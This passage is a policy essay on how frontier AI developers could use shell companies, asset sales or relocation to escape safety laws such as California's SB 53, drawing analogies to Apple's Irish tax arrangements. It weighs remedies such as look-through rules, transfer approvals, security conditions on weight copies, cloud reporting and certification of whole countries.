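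A developer's motive would also differ from Apple's. Apple's saving grew with its profit, while the paperwork for a safety law costs about the same whether a model earns €10 million or €10 billion. Delay costs more. If Tamarisk's turnover is €20 million a day and a new model would add 20%, each month of delay costs it about €120 million in sales. A developer would therefore care more about the length of a review than the cost of the tests, and a regulator could reduce the incentive to avoid its rules by hiring enough staff to review models quickly.

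### Where it holds

Apple Sales International met neither of two definitions of tax residence, and a model's developer and its later owner can similarly both fall outside SB 53's definition of a large developer. Suppose an independent laboratory with $100 million in revenue trains a frontier model and sells it to an unrelated company that only runs it. The laboratory is too small to count as a large developer, and the buyer doesn't count because it hasn't trained a model, even if its revenue is far more than $500 million. Neither company therefore has to publish a safety framework.

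This arrangement is difficult to finance. If the buyer controls the laboratory, the two are affiliates and the law adds their revenues together. If the buyer pays $2 billion for the model, the payment counts as revenue and the laboratory becomes a large developer the following year. The buyer could instead make a large investment without taking control. This has some precedent, since Microsoft has held rights to OpenAI's models without controlling OpenAI.

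An AI developer could use a company with no staff to take on responsibility for a model, much as Apple used a head office with no staff to receive profit. Under the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, a developer could have shed its duties by selling a risky old model, with all the rights in it, to a shell company. New York would then have had to deal with a company that could neither test the model nor pay a fine. A rule that lets duties pass to a buyer should therefore require the buyer to have qualified staff and enough money.

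Governments also compete for business, and may take a company's side against other governments. Ireland spent years in court trying to avoid collecting €13 billion from Apple. A country that hosted a developer's servers might be just as reluctant to inspect them strictly. Japan and Singapore have already adopted broad copyright exceptions for data analysis, which make them attractive places to train a model.

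### Rules for companies that can use the model

California could close the gap for buyers by imposing duties on anyone who can train, change or deploy a frontier model. A company with the only copy of a model would then have to assess the model's risks even if somebody else had trained it. Tamarisk Inc. could not escape these duties by giving away legal title to the weights, because its engineers could still change them.

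Such a rule would cover many harmless users. A hospital that fine-tunes a published model to summarise patients' notes, for example, both changes and deploys it. The European Commission's guidelines limit this burden. They generally treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. But someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computation, so an exemption for the hospital would also cover that person.

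Giving duties to several companies can also leave some tasks undone. Tamarisk might expect its cloud provider to check who uses the model, while the provider assumes that Tamarisk is checking. The law could reduce this risk by making one company responsible for each task and requiring the others to give it the information it needs.

A look-through rule works well against empty subsidiaries, because adding another one doesn't change how the rule applies. Tamarisk's business partners would have to do much of the work, since they would need to find out who owns the companies they deal with. The rule would most likely fail when an owner holds a stake just below the limit, like ByteDance's 19.9% of the American TikTok company. A test of actual control is harder to avoid than a percentage limit, but control may depend on private contracts that an outsider cannot check.

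Look-through rules also affect so many companies that governments may give them up in negotiations, as the United States did when it suspended its affiliates rule after an agreement with China.

### Approval before a transfer

China's catalogue shows how a government can require approval before technology is transferred. For weights, reviewing custody is usually more important than reviewing title, because a company with title but no copy can't run the model. Reviewing title can still warn officials early about a sale in which the buyer will later want the files and the training IP.

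The administrative burden depends on what needs approval. If Tamarisk serves customers from 30 data centres and updates its model every week, approving each new copy separately would require 1,560 applications a year. Approving each site and its operator once would be more practical. The developer could then send updates there until the owner or the security arrangements change.

A developer that ignored the rule could finish the transfer before an official began reviewing it. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. Approval rules therefore work mainly by deterring companies that have executives, customers or assets within the government's reach. They do little to stop a thief, or engineers who emigrate and rebuild a product from memory.

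Governments can also use the power to refuse for purposes other than security, such as gaining leverage in a trade negotiation. If officials do not have to give reasons, as in the Manus case, a developer cannot tell which purpose a refusal served. Published criteria and a deadline would make such use less likely, but governments tend to resist both where national security is involved.

### Conditions on every copy

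According to Zhou, Anthropic describes model weights in its prospectus as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. A developer with many copies has more places to defend. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of theft in a year and the risks are independent. With one copy the chance of losing the model is 1%, and with 30 copies it is

1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%.

If better security reduces the annual risk at each site to 0.1%, the total falls to about 3%. The real figures are unknown, and the risks are not independent, since one stolen administrator's password might give access to every site. The calculation still shows that a rule about the headquarters alone would be inadequate, because a thief gets the same model from the copy in Singapore as from the one in Texas.

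Security conditions are expensive, though. Small cloud companies that couldn't afford guarded buildings and screened staff might lose business to Amazon and Microsoft, and poorer countries might not get a local copy at all. A regulator would also need permission to inspect sites abroad, or would have to trust an auditor the developer pays. Even perfect security would not stop an authorised customer from misusing the model, and security would be no use once someone had published the weights.

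### Reports from cloud providers

Cloud companies could tell governments about customers who train very large models. These customers are difficult to overlook because they need so many chips. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 30,000 H100 chips for a little over three months, if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so a government could learn about a large share of training from the reports of a handful of firms.

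These reports would reveal when and at what scale a developer was training models, which competitors would like to know. Foreign customers might also prefer a provider that does not report to the U.S. government. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would have missed an American developer training a dangerous model in Virginia.

Reporting would also miss Google and Meta when they train on their own computers, unless the law covered owners of large clusters as well as companies that rent them out. A customer could split a training run among several providers, although the machines would then have to exchange huge amounts of data over slower connections. Cloud reports would make it much harder to detect someone using a copy of the weights than someone training a model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

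### Market access and certified countries

Regulators of a large market can demand a lot from a foreign developer. If safety tests cost Tamarisk €10 million a year, it will carry them out to keep €1.5 billion in European revenue, but not for a country where it earns €5 million. When a developer leaves a country, local customers lose the service, and the country is still exposed to harm from models used abroad.

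Small countries could have more influence by acting together. In 2023 Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of individual companies. It would check whether a country's laws and enforcement met agreed standards for civilian AI. Members could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting advanced chips and other inputs to those countries.

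The proposal borrows from civil aviation, where an international body audits how well countries oversee their airlines. It gives a host country a reason to enforce its rules, because if it treats one developer leniently, all of the country's exporters could lose their markets. That would help correct the kind of competition in which Ireland defended Apple.

It could also punish businesses that have nothing to do with AI development. A furniture maker in an uncertified country might lose foreign customers because it used a local model to plan deliveries. Customs officers could not detect this by inspecting the furniture, so they would have to rely on declarations from suppliers, who may not know which model the software they bought uses.

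Certification would also have to specify which country counts for each model. If legal title were enough, Tamarisk could train in an uncertified country, assign the weights to its subsidiary in certified Ireland and call the result an Irish model. A better rule would require certification for each country where the developer trains the model or keeps a usable copy. The rule would be harder to apply to copies than to training, because copies are easy to make.

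The most serious likely failure is political. The organisation would need to be willing to refuse the United States or China, and its members to stop buying from them. The global minimum tax faced a milder version of this problem, and its members agreed to exempt American groups from two of its main rules. A ban on American AI would hurt the importing countries far more than collecting a tax would.

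### Why governments may not agree

*AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025) explains this difficulty as a trade-off. It assumes that governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote their own countries' interests, and that companies respond strategically and sometimes try to capture the rules. Governments and companies then have to choose between the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which a company exploits differences between countries' rules, and the risk of fragmentation, in which it faces separate requirements in each country.

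Suppose 20 countries accept any model that has passed the tests in its home country. Tamarisk needs to pass only once, so it has a reason to choose the home country with the easiest tests. If each of the 20 countries requires its own tests, choosing a lenient home country no longer helps. But Tamarisk then has to pass 20 sets of tests, which a small competitor may be unable to afford.

If the 20 countries shared one test, they could avoid both problems. Lancieri and co-authors expect some countries with similar interests to form clubs of this kind, but they expect different interests and high stakes to obstruct wider agreement and push countries towards isolation. They base this on examples from competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing.

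The theory predicts the direction of the pressure but not its strength. Events in 2026 fit the theory fairly well, since the United States restricted foreigners' access to two models and China proposed licences for its own models. But both governments were also responding to security concerns, which might have led to similar measures even without regulatory competition.

A developer can also gain from weak rules without moving, as a Chinese company could if China's rules were weaker than Western ones. According to Zhou, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that competitors in less regulated regions could develop and release products faster than companies under stricter Western laws. The warning is weak evidence that this will happen, because prospectuses list almost anything that might hurt a company, partly to protect it from lawsuits.

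An EU import condition would answer that concern within the EU, because the competitor would need to meet the same standard to sell there. It would not help in Brazil or Indonesia, where both companies might compete under looser rules. This is the best argument against a strict rule in one country alone, and it applies even if nobody moves a company, a file or a title.

### Are threats to leave credible?

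In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said that it had no plans to leave. OpenAI was not in a strong position to threaten to leave, because it was already opening an office there. It had set up OpenAI Ireland two months earlier, and in February 2024 the Irish company took over the service for EU users.

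A similar dispute arose in California in 2024, when OpenAI argued that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced it, replied that moving headquarters would not help because the bill covered companies that did business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he publicly objected to how it selected models by size and cost, so the veto is not good evidence that the threat worked.

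SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic was still headquartered in San Francisco when it filed its prospectus in October. That is weak evidence against such threats in general, because Anthropic had supported the law. A developer that strongly opposed it would be a better test.

Companies sometimes leave a jurisdiction when moving is easy. Tesla moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. The next year, Delaware changed its company law to try to keep other businesses. Tesla's threat was believable because it could move without relocating its factories or engineers, and Delaware stood to lose fees and legal work. An AI developer could also threaten to move its incorporation, but a safety law based on where models are trained or sold would still apply.

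Redwood Research argues that the US government would stop a frontier developer from leaving, which makes a threat of complete relocation less credible. But a developer can still threaten to make its future investments elsewhere. Tamarisk can't easily move its Californian researchers to Dublin, but it can build its next data centre in Sweden or hire its next 200 people in Singapore. A government might also give in to a threat it thinks is probably a bluff. A 5% chance of losing €2 billion a year in wages and taxes is an expected loss of €100 million a year, which may be more than the government is willing to risk for a rule whose benefits are hard to measure.
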